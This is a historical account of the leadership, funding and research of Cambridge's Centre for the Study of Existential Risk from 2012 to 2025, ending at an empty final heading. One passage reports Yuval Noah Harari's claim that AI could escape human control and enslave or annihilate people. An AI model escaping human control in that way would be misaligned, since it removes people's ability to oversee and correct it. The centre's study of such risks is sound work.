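# Leadership of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk since 2019

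## What CSER is and how it was led before 2019

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, known as CSER, is part of the University of Cambridge. Its researchers study threats that could kill off humanity or wreck civilisation, including engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). A philosopher, an astronomer and a software engineer founded it in 2012. Four people have run it since then, one of them twice:

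- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, founding Executive Director, October 2014 to 2019
- Catherine Rhodes, Executive Director, 2019 to 2021
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Acting Director, 2021 to 2023
- Matthew Connelly, Director, July 2023 to 2025
- S. M. Amadae, Director, from March 2025

### What CSER studies

CSER's researchers work with two overlapping categories. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not it threatens extinction. The field has no settled threshold, but *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, which Avin, Sundaram and colleagues prepared for a UK parliamentary committee on CSER's behalf, mentions two that other writers use: the loss of at least 10% of the human population, or more than 10 million deaths. The Black Death would qualify. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation might not recover. By definition, humanity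 has never experienced such a catastrophe, so researchers have no past cases to learn from, and any response has to come beforehand.

Huw Price, the philosopher among the founders, did not want his colleagues to strictly separate existential risks from lesser catastrophes. Speaking to the journalist Richard Sergay around 2017, in *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, Price said that most pandemics from synthetic biology would not be existential, even if they killed millions. An existential one would have to involve something like a virus that attacked every species of grass. But Price preferred to treat the two categories together, because a sharp line would cut across the interests of the academics CSER hoped to attract.

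In 2018 CSER researchers, including Rees and Ó hÉigeartaigh, published a scheme for classifying such risks. It classifies a catastrophe by the critical system that fails, how the damage spreads around the world, and how people fail to prevent or contain it. A disease, for instance, attacks the human body, spreads through transport networks and personal contact, and becomes a global disaster if nobody contains it in time. The same three headings apply to crop failures and software, with no special place for AI.

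### The founders and their three visions

CSER began with a conversation about AI in 2011, when Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the founders of Skype. Price writes in CSER's *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn thought an AI accident was as likely to kill him as heart disease or cancer. Price later introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, whose 2003 book *Our Final Century* was about threats to humanity. The three agreed to set up a centre. Its website went up in June 2012 and the University of Cambridge announced the plan that November.

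The announcement already covered biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change as well as AI. In *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, Hebden (2015) attributed this breadth to Rees, under whose influence the centre quickly took on synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering.

The founders also disagreed about what kind of centre they wanted. At a panel for CSER's tenth anniversary (CSER, 2021), Tallinn recalled three visions: a centre with strong links to the UK government, one that would increase the topic's impact, and one that would do "hardcore" academic research. CSER did not record which founder held which vision. Its staff tried to include all three in the mission statement, which allowed later leaders to emphasise policy, public attention or scholarship without departing from the founding purpose.

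Tallinn also recalled that money, talented researchers and academic respectability were in short supply in 2011. Price told Hebden that the founders had deliberately filled the advisory board with eminent people, including Stephen Hawking, "to counter any perception of flakiness".

### What running the centre involves

Raising money was harder. As Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out to Hebden, a university does not fund a centre just because its founders are famous. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) describes CSER's position 17 months after the announcement. CSER had received £60,000 from Tallinn, some of it already spent, and a further £24,000. A donor had promised £50,000 a year for three years, about £20,000 a year less than the cost of one postdoctoral researcher. No research programme had started. A large bid to the European Research Council had reached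 a late stage and failed, and so had a smaller one to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*.

The head's job depended on this fundraising. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that an estimated £1.5 million to £2 million would pay for a full-time director, four postdocs and half an administrator for three years. He warned that finding the right director could be a significant hurdle even with the money. CSER's first postdocs started in September 2015.

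Grants of this kind pay for staff for a few years at a time, and somebody has to manage the gaps between them. Ó hÉigeartaigh knew the problem from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an older centre in the same field, where he was also a manager. FHI had recently run down its reserves to keep two researchers between grants. He estimated that a researcher there cost about £55,000 a year, or £77,000 with travel, events and a share of supervision and administration.

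A centre also needs a part of the university that is willing to keep hosting it. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) hosted CSER at first. CSER now belongs to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which dates from 2023, according to CSER's *About us*. The closure of Oxford's FHI shows how much a host's support can matter. According to *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down*, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

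### Who sets the topics

A director of CSER has only partial control over what the centre studies, because funders generally pay for particular subjects. Around 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Curriculum Vitae*, listed four current grants:

| Subject | Amount |
|---|---|
| Methods for managing risks from emerging technology | £1.8 million |
| A complementary project on high-impact technologies | £0.8 million |
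| Extreme technological risk and the global environment | £0.3 million |
| AI policy, jointly with Oxford | £1 million |

A director could not freely move money between environmental work and AI. Research posts were also tied to particular funders. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Sergay that the Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for five postdocs, who worked on horizon-scanning, decision theory for AI and responsible innovation, among other things. Other funders paid for the specialists in synthetic biology, environmental tipping points and AI policy.

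There is clearer evidence from Oxford of how much such funding constrains researchers. In 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that two people at FHI, its director Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Daniel Dewey, could work almost entirely on what they thought most important. The rest could largely do so, but under "fairly substantial constraints from institutional funders". He was describing FHI, but CSER was seeking the same kinds of grant.

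Researchers also influence the agenda. They come from law, philosophy, bioscience or ecology and mostly continue in those fields, and some have a second employer or funder. In a spring 2019 report to its Management Board, CSER described two new postdocs with such arrangements. Ellen Quigley studied how large investors could reduce climate risk, and a centre at Cambridge's business school paid part of the cost. Jess Whittlestone worked on AI policy while also holding a post at another Cambridge centre.

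A director still has considerable discretion over which grants to pursue, whom to appoint and which officials to brief. But a shift in CSER's topics after a new leader arrives could equally come from a funder's decision or from one busy researcher moving on, so the timing alone is not enough to identify the cause.

### Ó hÉigeartaigh as founding Executive Director

Biographies of Ó hÉigeartaigh give different start dates, mainly because he moved from Oxford to CSER gradually. A geneticist by training, he had managed research programmes at Oxford since 2011. According to Hebden, he joined CSER's founders in November 2012. *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, dates his work on establishing CSER from 2013, when he was signing himself as its acting academic manager. In April 2014 he was increasing his time on CSER from 30% to 80%. His CV dates his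 title of Executive Director from October 2014, and Cambridge's staff records list him as an employee from April 2015, the month he left FHI. These dates are compatible, and October 2014 is the best date for the start of his formal leadership.

Ó hÉigeartaigh shared the leadership with Price, who was Academic Director and still held that title when Sergay interviewed him. Price described his role as that of an "enabler" who helped build communities of researchers. All three founders had other commitments, and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in his *Update* that their time was better spent on contacts only they could make, while someone like him wrote the grant applications and dealt with the bureaucracy.

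His role was more than administrative. CRASSH credits him with taking CSER "from concept to physical centre" by developing its research vision with the founders, securing its funding and recruiting its researchers. This comes from an institutional biography, which is naturally flattering, but the record supports its main point. CSER could not afford one postdoc in April 2014 but had several at work by the end of 2015. According to the Centre for Science and Policy, he led CSER's major research projects from 2015 until 2020, so he remained heavily involved in its research even after Rhodes became Executive Director.

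### AI among the centre's subjects, 2012 to 2018

CSER's first prominent contribution on AI came before it had a research team. From 2 to 5 January 2015, AI researchers met economists, lawyers and company founders in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss the future of AI. Elon Musk and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind attended. CSER has fairly said that it helped organise the meeting, but the main organiser was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists CSER, Tallinn and FLI as sources of money and organisational support.

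The conference produced an open letter calling for research on making AI safe and beneficial as well as more capable. Thousands of researchers eventually signed it. Musk then gave FLI $10 million for a research programme, as FLI reported in its *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015). Some of FLI's grant money soon went to Cambridge to support a joint AI research centre with Oxford under Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh.

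In December 2015 the University of Cambridge (2015) announced a much larger grant, £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, for a new centre on AI. This became the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which had funding for ten years and partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. It opened in October 2016. Staff at CSER and CRASSH had developed the proposal, but CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) stated that CFI would stand alone. Price became CFI's Academic Director.

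The Leverhulme grant was worth more than twice as much as the four grants on Ó hÉigeartaigh's CV combined. From 2016, much of the AI research that CSER had helped to start took place at CFI, so CSER's own output understates how much Cambridge was doing. Price told Sergay that CFI, unlike CSER, would look at the benefits of AI as well as the risks. He said that the designers of a self-driving car know it should go safely from A to B, but that nobody yet knew where B was for AI as a whole.

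CSER kept its own work on AI risk, and the best-known product of that work was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that grew out of a workshop CSER ran with FHI. The workshop used structured expert elicitation, a way of collecting specialists' judgements that is meant to control for their biases. The report covered threats to digital and physical security and the manipulation of information. It also suggested that researchers might sometimes need to assess the risks of a result before publishing it.

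In early 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing some of its results. *Existential Risk*, a University of Cambridge case study for Britain's national research assessment, presents this as OpenAI acting on CSER's recommendation. Universities write these case studies to show their influence, and the supporting testimonial on this point came from the Partnership on AI, an industry coalition, not from OpenAI. The timing makes some influence plausible but does not show that OpenAI would have published on time without the recommendation.

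Expectations about AI were far more modest then. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Sergay around 2017 that existing systems were not capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, but that systems in 20 to 50 years might be. Hardly any of the experts he had spoken to expected AI with general, human-like abilities in less than 20 years. His nearer-term worries included autonomous weapons, cyber attacks, lost jobs and biased loan decisions.

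Biological and environmental risks were at least as important to the centre. CSER opened its monthly seminar series in March 2015 with a debate on experiments that had made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch multiplied the small chance of a leak by the death toll of a pandemic, and calculated that a year of such work in a single laboratory was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths. Derek Smith, who had co-written one of the studies, replied that scientists needed the knowledge to prepare for a natural outbreak.

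The economist Partha Dasgupta, who chaired CSER's Management Board, co-organised a workshop at the Vatican in May 2014 that contributed to the Pope's encyclical on climate change a year later. Cambridge counts this among CSER's successes, but CSER had no research programme of its own at the time, and most of the credit belongs to Dasgupta.

By the spring of 2019, CSER was reporting to its board on four areas of research: biological risks, the global environment, AI, and the management of extreme technological risk in general. The many AI entries included advice to a United Nations panel, a workshop with over 20 papers on AI safety, and a series of exercises in which Shahar Avin, a CSER researcher, led participants from AI companies through possible futures. CSER's researchers and advisers had three books still to come out that year, about the Fukushima nuclear accident, species extinction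 and population ethics.

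## Catherine Rhodes and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019 to 2023

Catherine Rhodes took over as Executive Director in April 2019. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report*, from September of that year, announced the change and listed Ó hÉigeartaigh as Co-Director. By that month Rhodes had also sent evidence to a parliamentary committee as Executive Director, so the April 2020 date sometimes given for her appointment is a year too late.

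### Rhodes's career and ideas

Rhodes trained in international relations. She wrote her PhD at the Bradford Disarmament Research Centre, as part of a project to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned germ weapons since the 1970s. From 2008 to 2015 she worked at Manchester University, where she studied how international organisations get scientific advice and who governs the use of genetic resources. According to her CSER profile, she then spent three years as an Academic Project Manager at the centre. Her appointment was therefore an internal promotion, which CSER presented as part of a reshuffle of directors' duties, not as the result of a search.

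Rhodes's central idea is that powerful technologies and weak or missing governance are each dangerous, and most dangerous in combination. In an early paper, which CRASSH lists among her key publications, she treated Britain's 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease as a failure to apply international safety standards. The virus had escaped from a laboratory site.

She explained the idea more fully to Sergay while she was still a project manager. She saw two main weaknesses in the Biological Weapons Convention. The first was that nobody checks whether countries comply. Under the equivalent treaty on chemical weapons, inspectors can visit a factory and confirm that it makes what its owners declared. Negotiators tried to create a similar system for biology in the 1990s, but the attempt collapsed around 2001. Biology is hard to inspect because making a vaccine can take much the same equipment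 and materials as making a weapon. The second weakness was that the treaty's members review scientific developments only every five years, while gene editing can change substantially in one or two.

Another of her examples was the gene drive, a technique that spreads a trait through a wild population much faster than normal inheritance would. Scientists could use it to stop mosquitoes from carrying a disease. But most laws on genetically modified organisms assume that a released organism will not spread far, whereas a gene drive is meant to spread and might be impossible to reverse. Rhodes thought regulators had not grasped how urgent this was.

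She did not always want stricter rules. She suspected that Europe was keeping useful genetically modified products off the market for unstated political reasons. She also doubted that governments could control knowledge, since the gene sequences of pathogens from old weapons programmes are already online. She put more hope in professional norms, and thought biologists should know that scientists have worked on such programmes and should agree among themselves on what not to do.

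Rhodes told Sergay that no biological threat was likely to be existential by itself, although one might be in combination with other disasters. Despite her specialism, she thought biotechnology alone might rank below general AI. She ranked climate change and overpopulation above both for the time being, because a climate tipping point seemed quite probable compared with most other existential risks.

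Her talks and policy work in 2019 reflected these priorities. She spoke in Cambridge on whether international governance was ready for new technologies, and in Manchester on "mundane" crises and failures of governance. She chaired a group on foresight at a NATO-sponsored workshop on synthetic biology, and contributed to three submissions to Parliament's inquiry into biosecurity. At a retreat for Australian business leaders and policymakers, she spoke about climate change and ecological breakdown. None of the talks CSER listed for her that year was specifically about AI.

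### Funding and the division of work

The new division of responsibilities made it unlikely that a director with these views would move CSER away from AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes explained in *Fundraising Success* that Rhodes would lead a collaboration with BioRISC, a biosecurity initiative at St Catharine's College, Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had already been overseeing CSER's AI work, would continue to do so as leader of AI:FAR, a joint programme with CFI.

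In the same announcement, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes reported that the Isaac Newton Trust, which funds research at Cambridge, had awarded CSER a five-year grant, and that other donors had added matching funds. Together with some new and renewed grants, this would support the centre from 2019 to 2024. They described the funding as the end of CSER's time as a "start-up" but did not publish the amount.

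Funders still tied much of CSER's money to particular subjects. In September 2019 CSER was about to fill three research posts. The Isaac Newton Trust funded one on global justice until 2023, the Grantham Foundation funded one on population and the environment for three years, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation covered most of the cost of a one-year post on responsible innovation. Templeton was also backing a larger project at CSER. The foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* describes the project's aim as studying global risks as a class, since they do not arise in isolation. The project paid for three more appointments in early 2020, and none of the six posts was specifically about AI. Lara Mani, who had developed video games to teach people about volcanoes, studied how to communicate risk. Clarissa Rios Rojas worked on public policy, and Catherine Richards became a part-time assistant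 to Rees.

### The centre during COVID-19

Rhodes had told Sergay to expect an influenza pandemic within a few years, with millions or even hundreds of millions of deaths. A coronavirus caused the pandemic that arrived in 2020. CSER's staff began working entirely from home, and the centre postponed its spring conference to November and moved it online.

CSER's researchers treated COVID-19 as a case study of how humanity responds to global risks, rather than as a threat to civilisation, and helped where they had relevant expertise (CSER, 2020). Rhodes and several colleagues contributed to a list of 275 ways to reduce transmission of the virus, including physical isolation, better cleaning and keeping pets from spreading it. The team gathered these from official guidance, contacts in other countries and social media, but did not test which ones worked. They intended decision-makers to cut the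 list down to the options that suited their problem and then examine those properly. The list received wide press coverage and a positive response from the Irish government's chief scientific adviser, though CSER did not report that any government had changed its policy as a result.

The pandemic also created work on AI. As governments rushed to adopt contact-tracing apps and other data tools, CSER's researchers wrote about the risks and briefed British politicians. It would be hard to credit or blame a director for a subject that arose this way.

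CSER's first listed highlight for the summer of 2020 was the University of Cambridge's decision to stop investing in fossil fuels. Quigley's work on responsible investment had produced a study of the arguments for and against divestment, with costed options for an endowment of about £3.5 billion. She had been working with the university's Chief Financial Officer since 2019, so CSER's claim to have contributed to the decision is credible.

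### The AI hires of 2020

Six researchers joined CSER between May and September 2020, and three of them worked on AI:

- John Burden, a computer scientist, studied how to measure the capability and generality of AI systems.
- Jess Whittlestone worked on AI ethics and policy, and in particular on what people could do now to make AI safe in the long term.
- Matthijs Maas, a lawyer by training, studied how international rules could adapt to dangerous technologies such as military AI.

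Of the others, Freya Jephcott worked on epidemics that go unnoticed, Tom Hobson on the military use of biotechnology, and Alex McLaughlin on global justice.

Burden's post came from a grant held by Ó hÉigeartaigh and the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo, as CSER had reported that February. McLaughlin's subject matches the post the Isaac Newton Trust was funding. The remaining four appointments match four posts, three junior and one senior, that CSER had opened to applicants from "any relevant field". If these four filled those posts, CSER was free to choose the subjects and gave two places to AI and two to biology. This is some of the best available evidence of the centre's own priorities under Rhodes, though there is no record of how much say she had in the appointments.

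Whittlestone, a senior AI researcher, came from CFI, so her move did not enlarge Cambridge's AI research. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, soon recruited her as its head of AI policy from March 2022. By then Ó hÉigeartaigh, the director most closely associated with AI, was running CSER again.

### Counting the AI papers

CSER's regular reports on its activities begin with a list of highlights, including new papers. Three of these lists, from CSER in February 2020, CSER that autumn and CSER (2022), are detailed enough for a count:

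| Period | Papers | On AI | Subjects of the AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About four months to early 2020 | 6 | 1 | When to publish AI research |
| May to September 2020 | 9 | 4 | Cooperation between cultures; ethics in a crisis; AI safety (two papers) |
| May to September 2021 | 12 | 4 | Benchmarks; government monitoring; regulation; farming in India |

The share of papers on AI went from 17% to 44% and then to 33%, but there are far too few papers to show a surge under Rhodes followed by a slight retreat. The first two periods had 15 papers between them, five of them on AI. If the first period's six papers were drawn at random from those 15, no more than one would be on AI 29% of the time.

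The percentages also depend on how a few papers are classified. The one about India concerned the adoption of AI in agriculture, not the dangers of AI, and leaving it out reduces the last figure to three in 12. CSER counted the divestment study as a peer-reviewed paper in its highlights for summer 2020, but put it under "Reports and preprints" in the full version of the same report. Without it, AI accounts for half of that summer's papers.

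The table omits some important work. In April 2020 Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI*, a long report on how AI developers could let outsiders check their claims about safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Haydn Belfield of CSER were among its many authors. It was not a journal paper, and it came out between the periods the table covers. CSER's policy papers would also give a different picture. Three of the six in its summer 2020 highlights were about AI, including one that warned armed forces against buying AI systems before they are safe.

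Even a clear trend would not show what a director had done, because papers take a long time to write. *Toward Trustworthy AI* appeared a year after Avin co-led a workshop on the same subject. The two safety papers of 2020 closely match the subject of Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hernández-Orallo's grant. One found that AI safety researchers concentrated on certain kinds of AI and did too little to anticipate new ones. The other proposed measuring a system's generality, its capability and how far it is under control, instead of dividing AI into "narrow" and "general". Two researchers with one grant may therefore account for half the AI papers in that period.

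### Ó hÉigeartaigh's return

Rhodes left the post in 2021, but the month is unclear. In May of that year CSER, which then had about 30 staff, advertised for a Deputy Director. *Deputy Director (Fixed Term, 3 years)* (CSER, 2021) describes the role as taking on day-to-day operations in support of the Executive Director, but does not name the Executive Director. By 8 December CSER was calling Ó hÉigeartaigh "our Executive Director". The Centre for Science and Policy describes him as Acting Director from 2021 to 2023, and CSER called him Interim Director in May 2023. These titles all refer to one period in charge. The papers from the summer of 2021 may fall under either leader, which is another reason not to attribute them to one.

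Ó hÉigeartaigh specialised in AI, but some of his clearest recorded views from this period are about climate change. At CSER's anniversary panel in late 2021, he said researchers should ask how climate change could make the world much less safe, for instance by interacting with other dangers or leaving people more exposed to them, rather than "how could climate change kill everyone". On this view, a drought that contributes to a war between nuclear powers belongs to the study of existential risk even if no plausible warming would kill everyone directly.

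Rees, on the same panel, wanted more attention to unlikely extremes: outcomes with perhaps a 5% chance or less that could be 20 times worse than the expected ones. The two approaches are compatible, but Rees's requires better climate models, while Ó hÉigeartaigh's also requires people who study food, conflict and disease. CSER's researchers had once doubted that such a small group could add much to climate science, but by 2021 they were more confident, partly because of Quigley's work with large investors.

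### "Climate Endgame"

CSER's researchers produced 24 publications in 2022. The best known was *Climate Endgame*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that August. Luke Kemp, a CSER researcher who also studied the collapse of past societies, wrote it with ten co-authors, including several prominent climate scientists. They argued that scientists had neglected the worst outcomes of climate change and proposed a research programme on them, covering mass extinctions, how warming could kill large numbers of people, and the weaknesses that allow one crisis to set off another.

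Their treatment of extreme heat shows the method. About 30 million people live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. They calculated that this number could rise to two billion by 2070 if emissions and population growth both stay high. They then looked at what else is in those places and found two nuclear powers and seven laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. Ó hÉigeartaigh had recommended very similar questions, but Kemp had been working on catastrophic climate change for years and did not need a director to suggest this one.

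Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied in the same journal that scientists were not neglecting the extremes, and that climate research already relied too heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Kemp and his co-authors answered that severe warming could also follow from lower emissions if the climate proves more sensitive than expected, and that societies might break down at lower temperatures than people assume. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as an extreme, since the critics were mainly discussing emissions while Kemp's group was also concerned with how badly societies might cope.

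### Cremer and Kemp's critique of the field

In December 2021 Kemp had also published a critique of existential risk research itself, *Democratising Risk*, with Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's FHI. It mainly criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they considered the most influential in the field. This approach combines the hope that technology will take people beyond their present biological limits with two ethical views. Total utilitarianism holds that the best future is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the distant future. Together, these ideas imply that the main reason to fear extinction is the loss of a vast and flourishing future population, and that it would also be a catastrophe if humanity survived but never achieved such a future.

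Cremer and Kemp objected that a small group was using this combination of values, which few people hold, to decide which dangers mattered to everyone. They also thought this approach confused the question of what could destroy humanity with the question of what kind of future is worth having. They criticised existential risk researchers for largely failing to learn from specialists in natural disasters, who study how exposed and vulnerable people are as well as the hazard itself. They warned that a belief in almost unlimited stakes could be used to justify dangerous remedies, such as mass surveillance. They wanted researchers to keep the ethics of extinction separate from the analysis of risk, to recruit more widely, and to give the public a say in policy.

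Some of this was already familiar at CSER. Its February 2020 report included a paper which found that people in the field often cited badly made estimates of existential risk when better methods were available. Seth Baum, another risk researcher, published a reply, and the authors responded that they largely agreed with him but that terms such as "existential catastrophe" needed more thought because they contain value judgements. The same report included a study that urged researchers to stop organising the subject around separate hazards.

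One answer to Cremer and Kemp is that people can want to prevent extinction without accepting total utilitarianism. Rhodes had told Sergay that she was motivated by the suffering of the billions who would live through a catastrophe. Another CSER paper argued that choosing extinction would wrong earlier generations, who had made sacrifices for their descendants. These examples show that the field does not need the techno-utopian approach, but Cremer and Kemp had a good case that the field's best-known definitions and arguments depend on it. Their call for democracy is harder to assess, because a public vote can settle how much risk to accept but not how large the risk is.

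The dispute also involved money. Donors from the effective altruism movement fund much of the field, and Cremer wrote on an online forum for the movement that some colleagues had feared losing grants if the paper came out. CSER also had donors with close ties to the movement. Kemp published the paper anyway while working at CSER, so its researchers had at least some freedom to criticise the ideas behind their own funding.

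Ó hÉigeartaigh's second period in charge was meant to be temporary. In autumn 2022 CSER advertised a new post of Director, which would replace that of Executive Director, with applications due by 16 October. He continued until the following summer. When CSER announced his successor, it said Ó hÉigeartaigh would stay at the centre and focus more on AI governance and safety.

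## Matthew Connelly, 2023 to 2025

Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University in New York, became the first permanent head of CSER with the title of Director in July 2023. CSER (2023) had announced the appointment on 15 May. He was the first outsider to run the centre, since Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped build it and Rhodes had worked there as a project manager. Connelly kept his professorship at Columbia while he was director.

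### The FLI grant

Most of CSER's known grants were for particular research projects, so a director's post needed separate funding. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, provided it. FLI states in *University of Cambridge* (2023), its page about a $1 million grant, that its support over the previous year enabled CSER to fund the post for a full five years, and that CSER could not have recruited a director otherwise. This is believable, even though funders like to take credit, because CSER had struggled to pay for a full-time director in its early years. FLI gave no breakdown of the $1 million, so some of it may have been spent on other things.

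FLI, best known for its work on AI, helped to pay for a director who specialised in other threats. It expected the director to support the whole range of CSER's activities, and did not present the grant as money for AI research. Its examples from 2022 began with "Climate Endgame" and a paper on huge volcanic eruptions. FLI mentioned AI once, among the subjects on which CSER had advised governments and international organisations, after pandemic preparedness and the nuclear risks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

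### Connelly's career before CSER

Connelly spent a year reading history at Cambridge before taking his first degree at Columbia and his PhD at Yale. He taught at the University of Michigan and the London School of Economics, and his first book, on Algeria's war of independence, won five prizes. He co-directed Columbia's social science research centre for the seven years before his appointment. He had also consulted for the US Department of Homeland Security, on a team that forecast long-range threats to critical infrastructure.

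Connelly directed the Hertog Global Strategy Initiative, a research programme on the history and future of planetary threats, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, from 2009 to 2013. Of his projects, this was the closest to CSER's own work. He had also taught courses on pandemics and on "The History of the End of the World".

He then turned to government secrecy. He told Columbia News, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, that he started History Lab in 2013 because the American system for releasing secret documents was breaking down. About 2,000 people were reviewing old records one page at a time, while millions with security clearances produced new secrets every day. Machine learning offered a way to cope with the volume.

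Connelly had already tried something similar by himself. According to Columbia Magazine's *The Ghost Files*, he used to photograph papers in archives, convert the images to text and run software that showed where people, institutions and companies had come into contact. Electronic records suit this method better than paper. The State Department's cables from the 1970s, for example, carry subject and secrecy tags. History Lab has since gathered nearly five million declassified documents, totaling more than 18 million pages.

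Connelly drew on this research for *The Declassification Engine*, published in February 2023. He argues that American officials classify far too much, which makes it impossible to protect the information that is truly dangerous. A reviewer for The Cipher Brief, a website about national security, found valuable insights in the book but also "runaway speculation". The reviewer thought it a fairly ordinary history despite its ambitions for computer analysis.

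### What a historian adds

There are no past existential catastrophes to study, but many have been predicted, and Connelly's career suggests two uses for those predictions. One is to examine how institutions behave when they expect a disaster. When CSER appointed him, he was working on a history of the end of the world that would analyse how big institutions had predicted and prepared for the worst threats.

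The other use is to check how predictions turned out. Connelly's *Fatal Misconception* (2008) is a critical history of the movement to stop the "population explosion". Experts were still warning of famine when the book came out, but fertility fell, and even China gave up its one-child policy. Connelly was an unusual successor to Rhodes, who had ranked overpopulation above AI as a threat. His example shows that a false alarm can lead governments to adopt drastic policies. It does not show that alarms are generally false, since people sometimes prevent a predicted disaster by heeding the warning.

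Connelly made a further argument on 27 February 2024, at a public event in Cambridge with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. According to a transcript of the event, Harari's *Disruption, Democracy & the Global Order* (2024), Connelly said political scientists sometimes tell him they can explain 97% of the variation across hundreds of wars, and asked what use that is if the exceptions are the First, Second and Third World Wars. The same problem arises throughout CSER's field, where a statistical model can fit the ordinary cases very well and still be useless for the rare ones that do most of the harm.

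Historians can examine one rare case in detail, but it is hard to generalise from it. Harari acknowledged this on the same stage, saying that historians can describe how fascism rose in the 1930s but still do not know why it rose then, and that history cannot predict the future. He uses history to map possible futures, especially the less intuitive ones, so that people can avoid the worst. Connelly made a similarly modest claim, that people need to know how the world got here to have any sense of where it is going.

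Connelly also used historical comparisons to question Harari's claim that a world war would make it impossible to deal with climate change or AI. He agreed that disasters set off other disasters, but said the effects do not all run in the same direction. He cited an estimate he had just heard that a blockade of Taiwan could cost the world about 10% of its economic output, and said the last real progress on climate change came when COVID-19 shut down much of the economy. He added that war would damage the environment in many other ways and would probably speed up the development of military AI. His argument concerned global systemic risk, which arises from connections between threats and weaknesses and not from one hazard alone.

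### Who led the work on AI

CSER's announcement of Connelly's appointment did not mention AI. It described his past work rather than plans for the centre, so it is weak evidence of what CSER intended to do, but it shows that the centre was not hiring him as an authority on AI risk.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was giving up the interim post to spend more time on AI, already had that role at Cambridge. He directed AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a joint programme of CSER and CFI. Sources differ on where the programme sits. AI: Futures and Responsibility's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Ph.D* describes it only as a programme at the University of Cambridge. The *Contributors* page of a book from Open Book Publishers places the programme and its director at CFI, but several of his former colleagues at CSER. A joint programme could easily be described in both ways, but the difference makes it difficult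 to say how much of Cambridge's AI work belonged to CSER.

Connelly was responsible for CSER as a whole, while the main programme on AI risk had its own director, much as under Rhodes. The two jobs had been combined only between 2021 and 2023, when Ó hÉigeartaigh did both. The change of director may have helped the AI work, because it freed him from running a centre just as politicians were starting to take an interest in the subject.

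Other researchers at CSER continued to write about AI. *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), a book by CSER researchers and others, has ten chapters, two of them on AI. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone wrote one, a history of research on AI as an existential danger, and Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke wrote the other, on military AI as a contributor to global catastrophe. Other chapters cover subjects including volcanoes, ecological breakdown and biosecurity. The book came out the year Connelly arrived, so it mostly reflects choices made before then.

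By January 2025, at the end of Connelly's directorship, CSER listed AI as one of several research areas, including global systemic risk and global justice. In 2019 AI had been one of four. The longer list does not mean that AI had lost staff or money. Some of the additions also predated Connelly, as CSER had employed a researcher on global justice since 2020. CSER describes this area as the study of how injustice between countries and peoples drives global risk. One of its questions is who should take part when governments and companies discuss how to govern such risks, which also applies to AI.

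### The Institute for Technology and Humanity

On 21 November 2023, four months after Connelly arrived, the university launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), which brought together CSER, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The philosopher Stephen Cave became its director. Universities do not usually create an institute in four months, so much of the planning probably took place before Connelly arrived.

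CSER continued as a centre within the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which described itself as an umbrella under which the centres would continue their own work and start new collaborations. According to the institute's *Our Research*, CSER still studies extreme risks, while CFI works on making AI broadly beneficial. Two of the three centres specialised in AI, and CSER had the broadest range of subjects. This gave CSER's director less reason to build a large AI programme of his own, though it also gave him easy access to AI specialists.

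Harari's research fellowship at CSER was one of the first results of the new arrangement and the first appointment in ITH's programme for distinguished visitors. CSER and King's College hosted his talk in February 2024. He named three existential threats: ecological collapse, disruptive technologies such as AI, and global war. He said that AI could escape human control within a few years and enslave or annihilate people. He compared existing AI systems to amoebas and warned that they might need only a couple of decades to reach the stage of *Tyrannosaurus rex*.

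Harari did not think fixed regulations would be enough, because nobody can anticipate what AI will do in 10 or 20 years. He wanted permanent institutions with enough talent, technology and public trust to respond to dangers as they appear. But he spent most of his talk on war, because he thought a united humanity could handle both AI and the environment. The journalist Gillian Tett, who chaired the discussion, told the audience that CSER's conference that September would take up many of the same themes. CSER had also hosted a Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk in 2022.

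### Connelly's views on AI

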